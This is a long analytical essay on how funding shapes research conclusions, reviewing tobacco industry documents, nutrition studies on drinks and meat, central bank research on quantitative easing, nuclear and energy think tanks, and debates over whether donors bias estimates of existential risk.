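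Tobacco companies used research to defend their sales. In 1978 the polling firm Roper advised the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, that the long-run answer to the passive smoking problem was to develop and publicise "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that passive smoking was harmless. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London describe a plan to "keep the controversy alive" by setting up teams of scientists around the world to review the literature or do new work on second-hand smoke. Lawyers made many of the funding decisions at the industry's Council for Tobacco Research from 1966. Between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on special projects, which lawyers helped to choose and design.

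Much of this came from selecting scientists whose views already suited the industry. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the approach to the founding of the council's predecessor in 1954, when a public relations executive persuaded the heads of the big tobacco companies that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it. The plan included amplifying scientists who already doubted that smoking causes disease. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science* quotes notes on how Philip Morris later recruited its consultants. Coordinators in each country listed possible scientists and asked them whether they were interested in indoor air quality, without mentioning tobacco. The company then collected their CVs and filtered out obvious "anti-smokers". Some of the remaining scientists may not have known that they were selected for their views.

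Other documents show companies interfering with the research itself. A large Japanese study of 1981 had linked lung cancer in non-smoking women to their husbands' smoking. This finding could be explained away if some of the women secretly smoked, because smokers tend to marry smokers. Three tobacco companies paid for a second Japanese study to support this explanation. Japanese investigators represented the study in public, but a tobacco law firm managed it and an industry scientist supervised it. Lee, the consultant, published the results in 1995 as sole author, acknowledging that several tobacco companies had given money. Yano, one of the Japanese investigators, had kept the original data and later reported that the published analysis left out data that did not support the explanation, and that the full data changed the conclusion. Philip Morris also owned a German laboratory that found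 the smoke from a smouldering cigarette to be more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, and did not publish the finding.

The tobacco industry also tried to change what counts as evidence. Philip Morris lobbied in Europe for standards under which policymakers would disregard any relative risk below 2. The pooled estimate for passive smoking and lung cancer was about 1.3, so policymakers would have disregarded it no matter how many studies agreed.

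Researchers on the other side of the dispute also complained of pressure. *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, by an author of a contested BMJ paper on passive smoking, cites two sociologists who described "efforts to prevent the making of specific scientific claims" during the controversy. Such pressure could have made independent reviews more uniform than the evidence warranted, but it does not reduce the 30%, which Lee's own team had calculated, to zero.

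### Soft drinks, juice and milk

No comparable archive exists for most food companies, so the evidence on food comes almost entirely from comparing published papers. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) covers 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk, published from 1999 to 2003. Only 111 declared a sponsor. Of these, 24 were funded entirely by industry and 52 had no industry funding.

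A coordinator removed the titles, journals and authors' names and gave the conclusions to two researchers, who classified them without knowing who had funded each study. Another researcher classified the sponsors without seeing the articles' methods or results. This researcher also judged whether each sponsor would benefit from favorable or unfavorable findings about the drink, since a dairy group might welcome a study that finds soft drinks harmful.

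In intervention studies, people consumed the drink and researchers measured the effect. None of the 16 funded entirely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the 19 without industry funding. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable or neutral conclusion were 6.2 times as high with industry funding. When neutral conclusions are excluded, the odds of a favourable one were 7.6 times as high, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 46, so the study indicates the direction of the effect much better than its size.

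Lesser and colleagues anticipated the objection that all scientists have biases, and answered that individual biases tend to cancel out across many scientists, since some build careers on a theory and others on debunking it, while financial interests push consistently in one direction. This argument holds only if the other biases point in different directions. If most nutrition researchers already distrust soft drinks, their errors will add up instead of cancelling.

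Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, studied reviews of sugary drinks in roughly the way Barnes and Bero had studied reviews of passive smoking. They found 17 systematic reviews of whether such drinks cause weight gain. These contained 18 conclusions, because one review reached different conclusions for adults and children. Two researchers who did not know the funding coded the conclusions. In reviews with ties to food companies, 5 of 6 conclusions were that the evidence did not establish a link, compared with 2 of 12 in the other reviews, a risk ratio of 5.0 (confidence interval 1.3 to 19). The one exception among the reviews with ties had declared a connection to an Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which, judging by its name, seems to have had no particular reason to defend sugary drinks.

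These reviews sometimes differ much less in their estimates than in their conclusions. One meta-analysis with ties to the American Beverage Association estimated that each extra serving raised children's body mass index by 0.03 (interval −0.01 to 0.07) and concluded that the association was "near zero". A later one without such ties estimated 0.06 (interval 0.02 to 0.10) in studies that followed children over time and concluded that the drinks promote weight gain. The two intervals overlap heavily. Some of the disagreement is also about which studies to include. The reviews varied a lot in their coverage, and those with and without industry ties both missed available studies. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues admit that the independent researchers might be the biased ones, but think this less likely, partly because the largest and best trials in children support a link between the drinks and weight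 gain.

The broadest summary, *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016), provides weaker evidence. This meta-analysis pooled eight reports covering 340 studies and found sponsored studies 1.31 times as likely to have favourable conclusions. The result falls just short of statistical significance (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.72), but this does not show that there is no funding effect. The estimate is close to Cochrane's ratio of 1.34 for conclusions in drug and device trials, though it is based on less data.

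The same meta-analysis did not settle whether sponsorship changes results as well as wording. Two reports checked whether sponsored studies were more likely to have statistically significant results, and neither found an association. One report compared effect sizes and found that sponsored studies reported smaller harmful effects of soft drinks on calorie intake and body weight. Five reports assessed the quality of methods, and none found a difference by sponsor.

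### Five hundred studies of meat

In May 2026, Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* They searched two databases for studies published from 2014 to 2023 on how eating meat affects health, and kept 500. These included 280 observational studies, 83 systematic reviews and 47 randomised trials. Of the 500, 78 had at least one of three ties: industry funding, declared conflicts of interest or authors affiliated with the meat industry.

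A conclusion counted as favourable if it reported a health benefit, the absence of an expected harm or better nutrition, and contained nothing negative about meat. It counted as unfavourable if it reported a harm, the absence of an expected benefit or worse nutrition, and contained nothing positive about meat. All other conclusions counted as neutral or mixed. One reviewer classified the conclusions before knowing each study's ties, and a second reviewer checked 10% of them.

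| Tie to the meat industry | Favourable conclusions in studies with the tie | Favourable conclusions in studies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry funding | 47 of 63 (75%) | 38 of 367 (10%) |
| Declared conflict of interest | 23 of 40 (58%) | 67 of 425 (16%) |
| Author affiliated with industry | 16 of 16 (100%) | 79 of 460 (17%) |
| Any of these | 54 of 78 (69%) | 28 of 323 (9%) |

The gap was even bigger for unfavourable conclusions, which only one of the 63 industry-funded studies reached, compared with 225 of the 367 independently funded studies (61%). Most of the industry money came from industry bodies such as the American Beef Checkoff, and almost none came directly from meat companies. Meat and Livestock Australia, one of these bodies, says it wants some of its nutrition research to "inform policy discussion on the role of Australian red meat".

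The odds of a favourable conclusion were about 23 times as high for studies with any tie as for studies without one. Teimouri and colleagues adjusted for study design and a quality score, because the tied studies scored lower on average (61% against 80%) and included more experiments, which tended to score badly. The adjusted odds ratio was 16.4, with an interval of 7.5 to 35.8. The quality score had no detectable effect. The adjusted model covers only the 391 studies that the researchers could score and leaves out others, such as non-systematic literature reviews, so the adjustment may not explain why the ratio fell.

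### "Sixteen times more likely"

The abstract of the meat review misreads an adjusted odds ratio of 16.4 when it describes studies with ties as "16 times more likely" to report favourable conclusions. About 9% of the studies without ties were favourable, and 16 times that would be 144%, which is impossible. Multiplying their odds of 28 to 295 (about 0.095) by 16.4 gives odds of 1.56, or a favourable share of about 61%, which is about seven times 9%. The raw shares of 69% and 9% give a risk ratio of 8.0.

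Much of this literature reports odds ratios as if they were ratios of probabilities. A BMJ news item said that reviews by authors with tobacco ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but by the raw counts, they were about seven times as likely. Lesser and colleagues wrote that articles funded entirely by industry were "four to eight times more likely" to favor the sponsor. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, a commentary published alongside their article, correctly wrote that the odds were four to eight times higher. The table gives both the odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities, calculated from the raw counts without adjustment.

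| Studies | Conclusions that suit industry, with ties | Without ties | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of passive smoking (Barnes and Bero) | 29 of 31 | 10 of 75 | 7.0 | 94 |
| Intervention studies of drinks (Lesser and colleagues) | 16 of 16 | 12 of 19 | 1.6 | infinite |
| Reviews of sugary drinks (Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues) | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Studies of meat, any tie (Teimouri and colleagues) | 54 of 78 | 28 of 323 | 8.0 | 24 |

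Lesser's odds ratio is infinite because no industry-funded intervention study reached an unfavourable conclusion, which makes the denominator zero. The row counts neutral conclusions as favourable to industry. This helps the sponsors' critics, but it is probably fair when the question is whether a drink does harm.

### How much to trust the meat figures

An eightfold gap is still very large, but the review has several weaknesses that could have inflated it. One is the coding, because a single reviewer made most of the judgments, and classifying conclusions before looking up the ties is a weaker safeguard than the one Lesser and colleagues used, since a reader can often guess the sponsor from the paper. Random mistakes make the two groups look more alike, so coding errors could have produced the gap only if they favored the conclusions expected from the ties, and it would take a great many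 such errors to turn 9% into 69%.

Teimouri and colleagues couldn't determine whether 99 of the studies had industry ties. Of these, 23% were favourable, more than among the independent studies and far fewer than among the tied ones. The researchers infer that their main figures are underestimates, but that isn't obvious. If all 99 had industry ties, 44% of tied studies would be favourable, against 9% of independent ones. If none did, the figures would be 69% and 12%. Either way, the risk ratio falls to between 5 and 6. Undeclared ties are a better reason to think the main figures are underestimates, because some studies counted as independent could have had them. Of the 63 studies that declared industry funding, only 33 declared a conflict of interest.

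The biggest problem is that sponsored studies may address different questions from other studies. Suppose one team asks whether bacon raises the risk of bowel cancer, and another asks whether lean beef gives older people enough protein. Both could be right, and the coding would count one as unfavourable to meat and the other as favourable. The researchers recorded the type of meat and the health outcome in every study but adjusted only for design and quality, so their model doesn't show how much of the gap would remain among studies of the same question. They also note that American researchers led 62% of the studies with ties and 14% of those without, but they didn't adjust for this difference either. The meat literature still lacks a test like Oostrom's comparison of identical drug pairs.

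Ten accurate studies of the benefits of beef protein would still mislead someone deciding how much meat to eat if the sponsor would never have paid for an eleventh on cancer. Lesser and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their sample, where every study funded solely by industry concerned a drink in which the sponsor had a commercial interest.

### From 1.3 to 8

Part of the difference between the pooled ratio of 1.31 and the eightfold gap for meat is arithmetic. When 65% of independent studies are already favourable, as in one of the large samples of drug trials, sponsored studies can be favourable at most 1.54 times as often, because the rate can't exceed 100%. Only 9% of independent studies of meat were favourable, so the ratio could be as high as 11. Odds ratios don't have this ceiling, and the odds ratio for meat (16 to 24) is still several times the one for drugs (about 4). Perhaps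 sponsors have more influence when they are defending a product against claims of harm. But the meat comparison also doesn't match studies by question, which probably explains some of the excess.

The weaker and stronger findings agree on the direction, and they all concern what authors concluded. Quality scores did not account for the gap in any of them, so a reader who checks only whether a food study is well designed will miss it. It is much less settled whether the underlying measurements differ, and three reports on food disagree. Counts of conclusions also can't show whether funders influenced studies or chose scientists who were already sympathetic. We know that tobacco companies hired sympathetic scientists and also interfered with studies, but only because lawsuits opened their files.

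## Policy research: central banks, nuclear weapons and energy

The drug, tobacco and food companies had products to sell. Central banks, ministries and foundations mostly don't, but they can have a policy to defend, and a finding that it failed would embarrass the people who chose it. Many funders of catastrophe estimates are more like these sponsors than like drug companies. The evidence for a funding effect in policy research is much thinner than in medicine, and the best of it concerns central banks.

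### Central banks judging their own policy

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought bonds on a huge scale to push down long-term interest rates, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). Economists dispute how well it worked, and many who study it work for central banks. In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) compared the findings of central bank researchers with those of academics. They searched two databases with 40 keywords, followed up citations, and found 54 papers that estimated the effect of QE or similar policies on output (the size of the economy) or prices in the United States, Britain or the euro area. About 60% of the papers' authors worked mainly for a central bank. Two teams of economists coded every paper independently, then compared their results.

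| Average finding | At least one central bank author | No central bank author |
|---|---|---|
| Peak effect on output | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Peak effect on prices | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Peak effect on output, per 1% of GDP spent on bonds | 0.28% | 0.11% |
| Peak effect on prices, per 1% of GDP spent on bonds | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

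Central bankers don't find larger effects just because they study larger programmes, since their estimates are also larger per 1% of GDP. In a regression controlling for country, number of authors and their experience, a paper written entirely by central bankers estimated a peak effect on output 0.72 percentage points higher than one written entirely by academics, and a peak effect on prices 1.28 points higher. The difference in the output estimates was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

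All 54 papers address much the same question, so they are easier to compare than the meat studies, where sponsored research may investigate different things. Authors still choose which programme to study, and someone hoping for a large effect could pick the one with the best reputation. When Fabo and colleagues compared papers on the same programme, the gap had the same direction in all 36 of their main regressions, but it was significant at the 5% level in only 17, down from 25.

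Central bankers were also about 32 percentage points more likely to simulate the economy with a model built on assumptions about how households and firms behave, rather than estimate the effect from past data. The gap did not shrink when the analysis controlled for the type of model, included only published papers, or gave more weight to papers with more citations.

The wording of the abstracts differed too. Fabo and colleagues made a list of adjectives, counting words such as "sizable" as positive and words such as "negligible" as negative. Central bankers used more positive adjectives, even when they described effects of the same size, though this last result was weaker. Two existing word lists showed no difference. One was designed for company reports and counts "argue" as negative, so it is probably unsuited to economics papers, but a result that depends on the researchers' own list still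 deserves some caution.

None of this shows which group is right. Central bankers know a lot about their own policy, and academics might be underestimating its effects. Fabo and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want readers to discount central bank research.

### Promotions and management review

A central bank pays its researchers' salaries and decides who gets promoted, so it has a longer-lasting influence on them than a company has on university researchers when it funds a single trial. A researcher who fears that an awkward finding will hurt her career may avoid it even if the fear is unfounded. Her boss, who also wants a promotion, may be reluctant to defend the finding to the board.

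To test this, Fabo and colleagues converted job titles into ranks on a six-point scale and checked how each author's rank changed after the paper came out. They had 33 usable author records, covering 27 people and 23 papers. Rank rose in 19 cases, fell in four and did not change in ten. Authors whose estimate of the peak effect on output was one standard deviation larger gained about 0.6 of a rank more, where a full rank is the step from Economist to Senior Economist.

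This is the most direct evidence on career rewards in the policy research covered here, but it's fragile. The 33 records exclude everyone whose job title showed no update within five years, and the relation is no longer significant when those people are included. Fabo and colleagues attribute this to out-of-date online CVs, which is plausible. It is harder to explain why larger price estimates had no relation to careers. Central bankers and academics disagree more about prices than about output, so if promotions drove the disagreement, we would expect banks to reward large price effects too.

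Promotion can also select for economists who believe in a central bank's policy. If it does, after ten years those economists decide which topics junior staff work on and which papers the bank releases.

Central bank managers have the opportunity to influence research. Fabo and colleagues surveyed the heads of research at 54 central banks and heard from 24, which employ more than 750 researchers. Managers at least sometimes assign research topics in 17 of the 24 banks, and they review every paper before publication in nine. In eight banks, the board at least sometimes has to approve papers. Much of this involvement probably improves the papers. But 18 banks said they at least sometimes reject a paper because its results are "not robust or not significant". This is publication bias inside the bank, and it may partly explain why every central bank paper found a significant effect on output.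 That explanation is a guess, because the banks in the survey overlap only modestly with the banks whose economists wrote the 54 papers.

The leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly opposed the European Central Bank's bond buying, known as quantitative easing (QE). If managers shape findings, Bundesbank researchers should therefore find weaker effects. Their papers put the peak effect on output 0.88 percentage points below the academic average, while papers from other euro-area central banks were 0.44 points above it. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output. For prices, Bundesbank estimates were higher than those of academics. Fabo and colleagues reply that German critics worried about QE causing too much inflation, not too little. This fits the price estimates, but an explanation that can accommodate both low and high estimates is hard to refute.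 The Bundesbank may also hire economists who are sceptical of QE.

Researchers were also no more optimistic about their own bank's programme than about other banks' programmes. This fits the explanation that the profession shares a belief in QE slightly better than the explanation that employees are protecting their employer, but the test is weak because few papers covered more than one country.

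### The dispute over outliers

In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, Weale and Wieladek (2023) reproduced the original results but objected to the use of ordinary regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors. A study twice as far from the line adds four times as much to that sum, so a few papers with very large estimates can create an average gap that most papers don't show. In this sample, nearly all the papers with extreme estimates have central bank authors.

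They re-estimated the gaps with two methods that are less sensitive to extreme values. Median regression minimizes the sum of the studies' distances from the fitted line instead of the sum of their squared distances, and the other method largely ignores studies very far from the line. For the peak effect on output per 1% of GDP, the gap between central bankers and academics fell from 0.164 to 0.062 with median regression and to 0.018 with the other method. For prices, it fell from 0.195 to 0.102 and 0.064, respectively. Only one of the 24 such estimates in their tables for output and prices has a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, but 23 are above zero.

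Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in a paper subtitled *Robust Evidence*. They argued that outliers should get less weight if they are mistakes, but that these did not look like mistakes. The five papers with the largest peak effects on output had all appeared in academic journals, and two of them had 741 and 316 citations. In speeches, officials such as Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, who both led the US Federal Reserve, had cited papers with some of the largest effects. Fabo and colleagues also estimated the gap at 19 points along the distribution of findings, from lowest to highest, for each of eight measures of QE's effect. The gap was positive at 151 of these 152 points, but mostly not statistically significant, and it tended to be larger near the top of the distribution.

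The reply is only partly convincing. Citations show that a paper was influential, not that its estimate was accurate. Speeches by central bankers are particularly poor evidence of accuracy, because the speakers were defending their own policy and may well have preferred the papers with the largest effects. The 151 positive results also come from the same 54 papers, so they amount to far fewer than 151 separate confirmations.

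Median regression is the right tool for testing whether a typical central banker reports a larger effect than a typical academic, and it suggests a small gap that could be due to chance. But the outliers belong in the analysis if we want to know whether the literature as a whole makes QE look better because central banks write much of it. The ten papers with the largest peak effects on output all had at least one central bank author, as did the 17 with the largest peak effects on prices.

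The outlier objection doesn't affect two of the findings. Weale and Wieladek confirmed the difference in the wording of abstracts. Outliers also can't explain why all the central bank papers but only half of the academic ones found a significant effect on output, since each paper counts only as a yes or a no. However, the published averages imply that the academic figure is based on only about ten estimates. Weale and Wieladek also call the career finding robust, but they report no test of it, and Fabo and colleagues wrote that the earlier version had not retested it.

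Almost everyone in this dispute has ties to a central bank. Weale sat on the committee that set the Bank of England's policy, and he and Wieladek disclose that they wrote one of the outlying papers while working at the Bank. Of the four people on the other side, one works at the National Bank of Slovakia, one works at the European Central Bank, and a third sits on the Slovak bank's board.

### Think tanks on nuclear weapons

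Researchers at think tanks publish with less outside checking than academic economists, and their funders often have a direct interest in government policy. *No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022) examines this for nuclear weapons, where critics have long complained that experts debate only a narrow range of options. One proposed reason is that only institutions that support the existing nuclear order get money and access.

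In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas checked the funding of 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks on foreign affairs and national security. All 45 acknowledged money from companies that make nuclear weapons systems, from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, or from both. Funding from donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons was tiny by comparison. Most of the think tanks did not disclose the exact size of donations, and some got only a small part of their budget from these companies and governments. The category of governments is also broad, since it seems to include those that have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's.

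They then interviewed analysts and the people who manage grants for funders. In rare cases, a funder or a think tank director acting for one had suppressed work, and one analyst said a project was cancelled after a major funder intervened. Self-censorship was more common. Most of the analysts admitted to adjusting their arguments or avoiding certain topics so as not to offend current or future funders, and several feared that bold proposals for disarmament would scare funders away. A grant manager at a company involved in producing nuclear weapons systems said its grants were meant to improve the brand and make recipients think twice before criticising the company, and was "not that interested in the research and analysis they produce".

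Egeland and Pelopidas think the most important mechanism is a funder's power to decide which think tanks and questions get money at all. This power works by selection, since an analyst who sincerely believes in deterrence will find it easier to get a grant than one who sincerely believes in disarmament.

The interviewees' accounts of self-censorship are valuable because self-censorship is almost by definition a form of influence, and people have little reason to confess to it falsely. But analysts who are unhappy with their funders may be more willing to talk about them, so what most interviewees report may not be true of most analysts.

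Egeland and Pelopidas's funding survey can't show how much the money changed what think tanks concluded, because it did not score their reports for or against deterrence. Even if it had, all 45 think tanks took the money, so there was no unfunded group for comparison. The data do show that exposure to the funding is close to universal and that some people felt its effects.

Other work on military funding has similar limits. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported on the nuclear weapons industry's funding of think tanks and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how it had affected their work, partly because few think tanks say who paid for a given report. Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found a clear correlation between arms-industry funding and what think tanks recommended on the war in Ukraine, but did not try to establish that the funding caused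 the recommendations. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that itself argues for military restraint, published his brief.

### University energy centres and natural gas

Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, measured the content of energy policy reports from 26 university centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. Oil and gas companies fund some of the centres, and three, at Columbia, MIT and Stanford, had received particularly large donations from the industry.

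The researchers collected 1,168,194 sentences that mention particular energy sources and scored each with VADER, a rule-based program that rates how positive or negative a text is. Sentences about natural gas were significantly more positive at the centres that depended heavily on fossil fuel money, and as positive as those in the publications of the American Gas Association, an industry group. At the less dependent centres, solar and hydro power scored higher than gas. The researchers also compared the centres with a group of environmental and climate organisations.

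Sorting the centres was difficult because many published nothing about their funders, so some in the less dependent group may have had more industry money than they disclosed. That would probably make the two groups look more alike than they are, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

Bigger doubts concern the measurement. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, point out that VADER rates the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. Their example, "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas", scores as very positive. They gave ChatGPT the 1,556 sentences about natural gas from Columbia's centre and asked for the sentiment towards gas. ChatGPT rated 24% as positive and 65% as neutral, whereas VADER had rated 68% as positive. They also found that about a third of the "sentences" were fragments of tables, page headers and references. The second most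 positive item from Columbia's centre was a jumble of footnotes from a report on Chinese climate policy.

This shows that VADER's scores for a given centre mean little, but the difference between centres could still be real. If VADER misreads every centre's reports equally badly, the errors would add noise without favouring either group. Bordoff and Heal reported ChatGPT's ratings only for Columbia. Even by those ratings, positive sentences outnumbered negative ones by at least two to one, but we can't tell whether that's unusual without figures for the other centres. Running ChatGPT, the better tool, on reports from all 26 centres would help.

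Their objection to the comparison group is stronger. Columbia's centre writes about markets and geopolitics as well as climate, including Russia's cuts to gas exports to Europe, while several of the comparison centres focus on climate and sustainability. A report on energy security will discuss gas differently from one on emissions, regardless of who paid. They also say the study played down results that did not fit. The less dependent centres were more favourable to oil than the fossil-funded ones, even though most of the donors earn far more from oil than from gas. The less dependent centres were also more positive about gas than about wind. Companies may care most about presenting gas as a clean "transition" fuel, but that explanation would have been made after seeing the results.

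Centres' reports and tweets were more positive when they mentioned companies that funded the centres, a result that partly avoids the problem of topics. The funding might have influenced the centres, or they might just have been thanking donors on Twitter.

The critics also have a stake, since Bordoff is the founding director of Columbia's centre, although Almond teaches at Columbia too. In *Response to Nature Climate Change Study*, they announced a longer paper, dated September 2025, which concludes that Almond, Du and Papp's analysis does not support the claim that funding influenced the centre's research. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025) notes that Almond, Du and Papp had not claimed to show causation. Little other research could settle the question. Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing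 switch to green energy* reports that a review of thousands of articles on industry-funded research found only a handful about oil and gas companies.

### Influence or selection?

The table ranks the three main studies by how well each separates influence from selection, starting with the best.

| Study | Gap in findings between funded and other work | Evidence of influence | Evidence of selection |
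|---|---|---|---|
| Egeland and Pelopidas, nuclear policy | Not measured | Analysts admit to self-censorship | Funders choose whom and what to fund |
| Fabo and colleagues, QE | Measured, but its typical size is disputed | Indirect: promotions, management review, the Bundesbank | Plausible but untested |
| Almond, Du and Papp, natural gas | Measured with a crude tool | Warmer mentions of funders | None |

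The interviews rank first only on this criterion. They show that both mechanisms exist but don't measure how much either one matters, and the central bank papers are far more informative about the size of a funding effect. Fabo and colleagues found several patterns that influence would produce, but a bank that hired and promoted people who already held favorable views would produce most of them too. They acknowledge that they have no evidence for or against such differences in prior beliefs. The energy study ranks last because its groups differ in subject as well as in funding, so it can't isolate the effect of funding, let alone explain it.

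A better test would follow the same researchers as they change employers. If an economist's estimates of QE's effects rose after she moved from a university to a central bank, selection on her earlier views could not explain the change. The 54 QE papers have too few repeat authors for this test, since 116 people share the 137 author credits and most wrote only one paper.

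## The view that money biases catastrophe estimates, upward or downward

Several critics think that the funding effect extends to estimates of catastrophic risk, but they disagree about its direction. Some think that the philanthropies that pay for much of the work on AI and pandemics make the danger look larger than it is, while others think that the companies that build AI make it look smaller.

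### A small field with a few rich donors

An institute that studies extinction risks may depend on grants from a foundation that wants to reduce them. If its researchers conclude that the risks are tiny, the foundation has little reason to renew the grants. This can bias estimates even if nobody lies, because estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe involves many debatable assumptions. A researcher whose job depends on the danger being taken seriously has a reason to accept the alarming ones a little too easily.

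Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, documented how few donors fund the field. Both worked in it, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin helped fund its $25 million AI safety programme. Jaan Tallinn co-founded Kemp's centre, and Musk sat on its advisory board. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given more than $14 million to Cremer's institute and $55 million to set up a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for risks from AI, not all of them existential, and $99 million for biosecurity. Campos and Schiff put its total for the AI field at $330 million by 2023, and think it hard to overstate how much this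 money let the funder express its own strategic preferences.

But money is a small part of Cremer and Kemp's argument. They mainly criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines the beliefs that humanity should develop beyond its present biological form, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that protecting the far future matters more than almost anything else. They think these beliefs distort the study of risk, beginning with its definitions. Under an early definition of existential risk, a world in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress counts as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction does. A broader definition produces a larger probability, and readers may not notice what the definition includes. Journalists have repeatedly reported the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of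 a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as a 1 in 6 chance of extinction.

Cremer and Kemp show who provided the funding, and they argue that at least one important funder, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, held views close to the scholars' own. But it is an inference that the money raised anyone's estimate, because they do not compare the estimates of people with different funders, and a donor and a scholar can share a belief without either having influenced the other.

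Their evidence also only partly fits a simple upward bias. Ord ranked AI as the largest risk of the next hundred years, but his policy recommendations favoured research on making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp point out that scholars of existential risk are often more willing to halt dangerous research in biology than in AI, and suspect that this is because the techno-utopian future requires AI. In the later book version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they criticise the field for aligning with the interests of elites who themselves contribute to existential risk. If they are right, the donors' money would favour a high estimate of the danger together with a remedy that lets AI companies carry on.

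The most important reply is that a drug company profits when a trial exaggerates the benefits of its drug, whereas a philanthropist who acts on an exaggerated risk wastes money. Donors therefore have a reason to want accurate estimates, and one with several causes can move the money to malaria or farm animal welfare if the danger turns out to be small. This reply is weaker for the people they pay. An institute devoted to a single risk can't switch to malaria, and a grantmaker who has spent ten years building a programme on AI risk may not want to hear that it was a mistake.

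### Warnings about losing funding

Cremer described the paper's path to publication in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of the field's funders and researchers belong to it. She and Kemp went through 28 versions of the paper and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected them to disagree. Some reviewers tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars told the pair privately that criticising the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said that she and Kemp did not know whether these fears were justified.

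Several funders publicly denied this. One commenter, Nick, wrote that he would not hold such criticisms against the pair or their institutions in any funding decision. Another wrote that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and others offered to fund critical work. A sceptical commenter thought the paper was poorly argued, and asked whether the threat of lost funding was real and what exactly people had done to stop publication. The post names nobody, so it leaves these questions unanswered.

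We therefore have a first-hand report of private warnings, but no evidence that a funder carried one out. The warnings still matter because people can censor themselves without any threat from a funder, as most of the nuclear analysts Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed did. The funders gave their reassurances after the paper was out, too late for anyone who had already decided to keep quiet. Cremer reports that many people thanked her privately for a paper they would not have dared to write, though people who send such messages are probably not typical of the field.

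These people feared the consequences of criticising the movement's ideas and leaders, which is different from publishing a low estimate. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% may feel no such fear. If researchers with low estimates did keep quiet, the published estimates would be too high on average even if each one was honest.

The discussion under the post also raised a problem that even well-meaning funders would face. The sceptical commenter thought that researchers who keep making bad arguments should eventually lose their funding, but admitted that funders who hold the dominant view would struggle to tell good criticisms of it from bad ones. If a grantmaker believes the risk is 10%, they will think an applicant who argues for 0.1% has made a mistake, and will probably find something that looks like one. An outsider can't tell whether the applicant lost the grant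 because of a weak argument or an unwelcome conclusion, and the grantmaker may not know either.

*How democratic is effective altruism really* quotes Cremer's later complaint that effective altruists ran an essay competition for critics and left 253 comments on the paper, but changed nothing that could have made a difference.

### Thorstad on exaggerated risks

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in a series on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, that prominent estimates of existential risk are exaggerated. Another series is about the power that billionaires exercise through philanthropy. In an interview, *Evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*, he discusses the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

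His paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* disputes a premise behind many high estimates of catastrophic risk from AI, that machines able to improve themselves would rapidly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, and that one bottleneck can slow a process even if everything else speeds up. Whether he is right depends on how AI research goes, not on who funds the estimates.

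Another paper, *High Risk, Low Reward*, bears more directly on incentives. It shows that a higher risk does not automatically make work on reducing it more valuable. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value *v*, and that each century carries the same probability *r* that humanity ends. The expected value of the future is then:

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *f* × *v* to that value, whatever the value of *r*. If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth 4 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises that to 4.5. If the risk is 1%, the future is worth 99 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises that to 99.5. The gain is half a century in both cases because a high risk in later centuries leaves less future to protect.

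A fundraiser who understood this would gain nothing by exaggerating the risk in every century. Enormous spending is justified only if the risk is high now and much lower later, a pattern philosophers call the time of perils. Many people who worry about existential risk believe in this pattern because they think the dangerous technologies are arriving now, and that people who survive them may learn to control them or settle other planets. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is weak.

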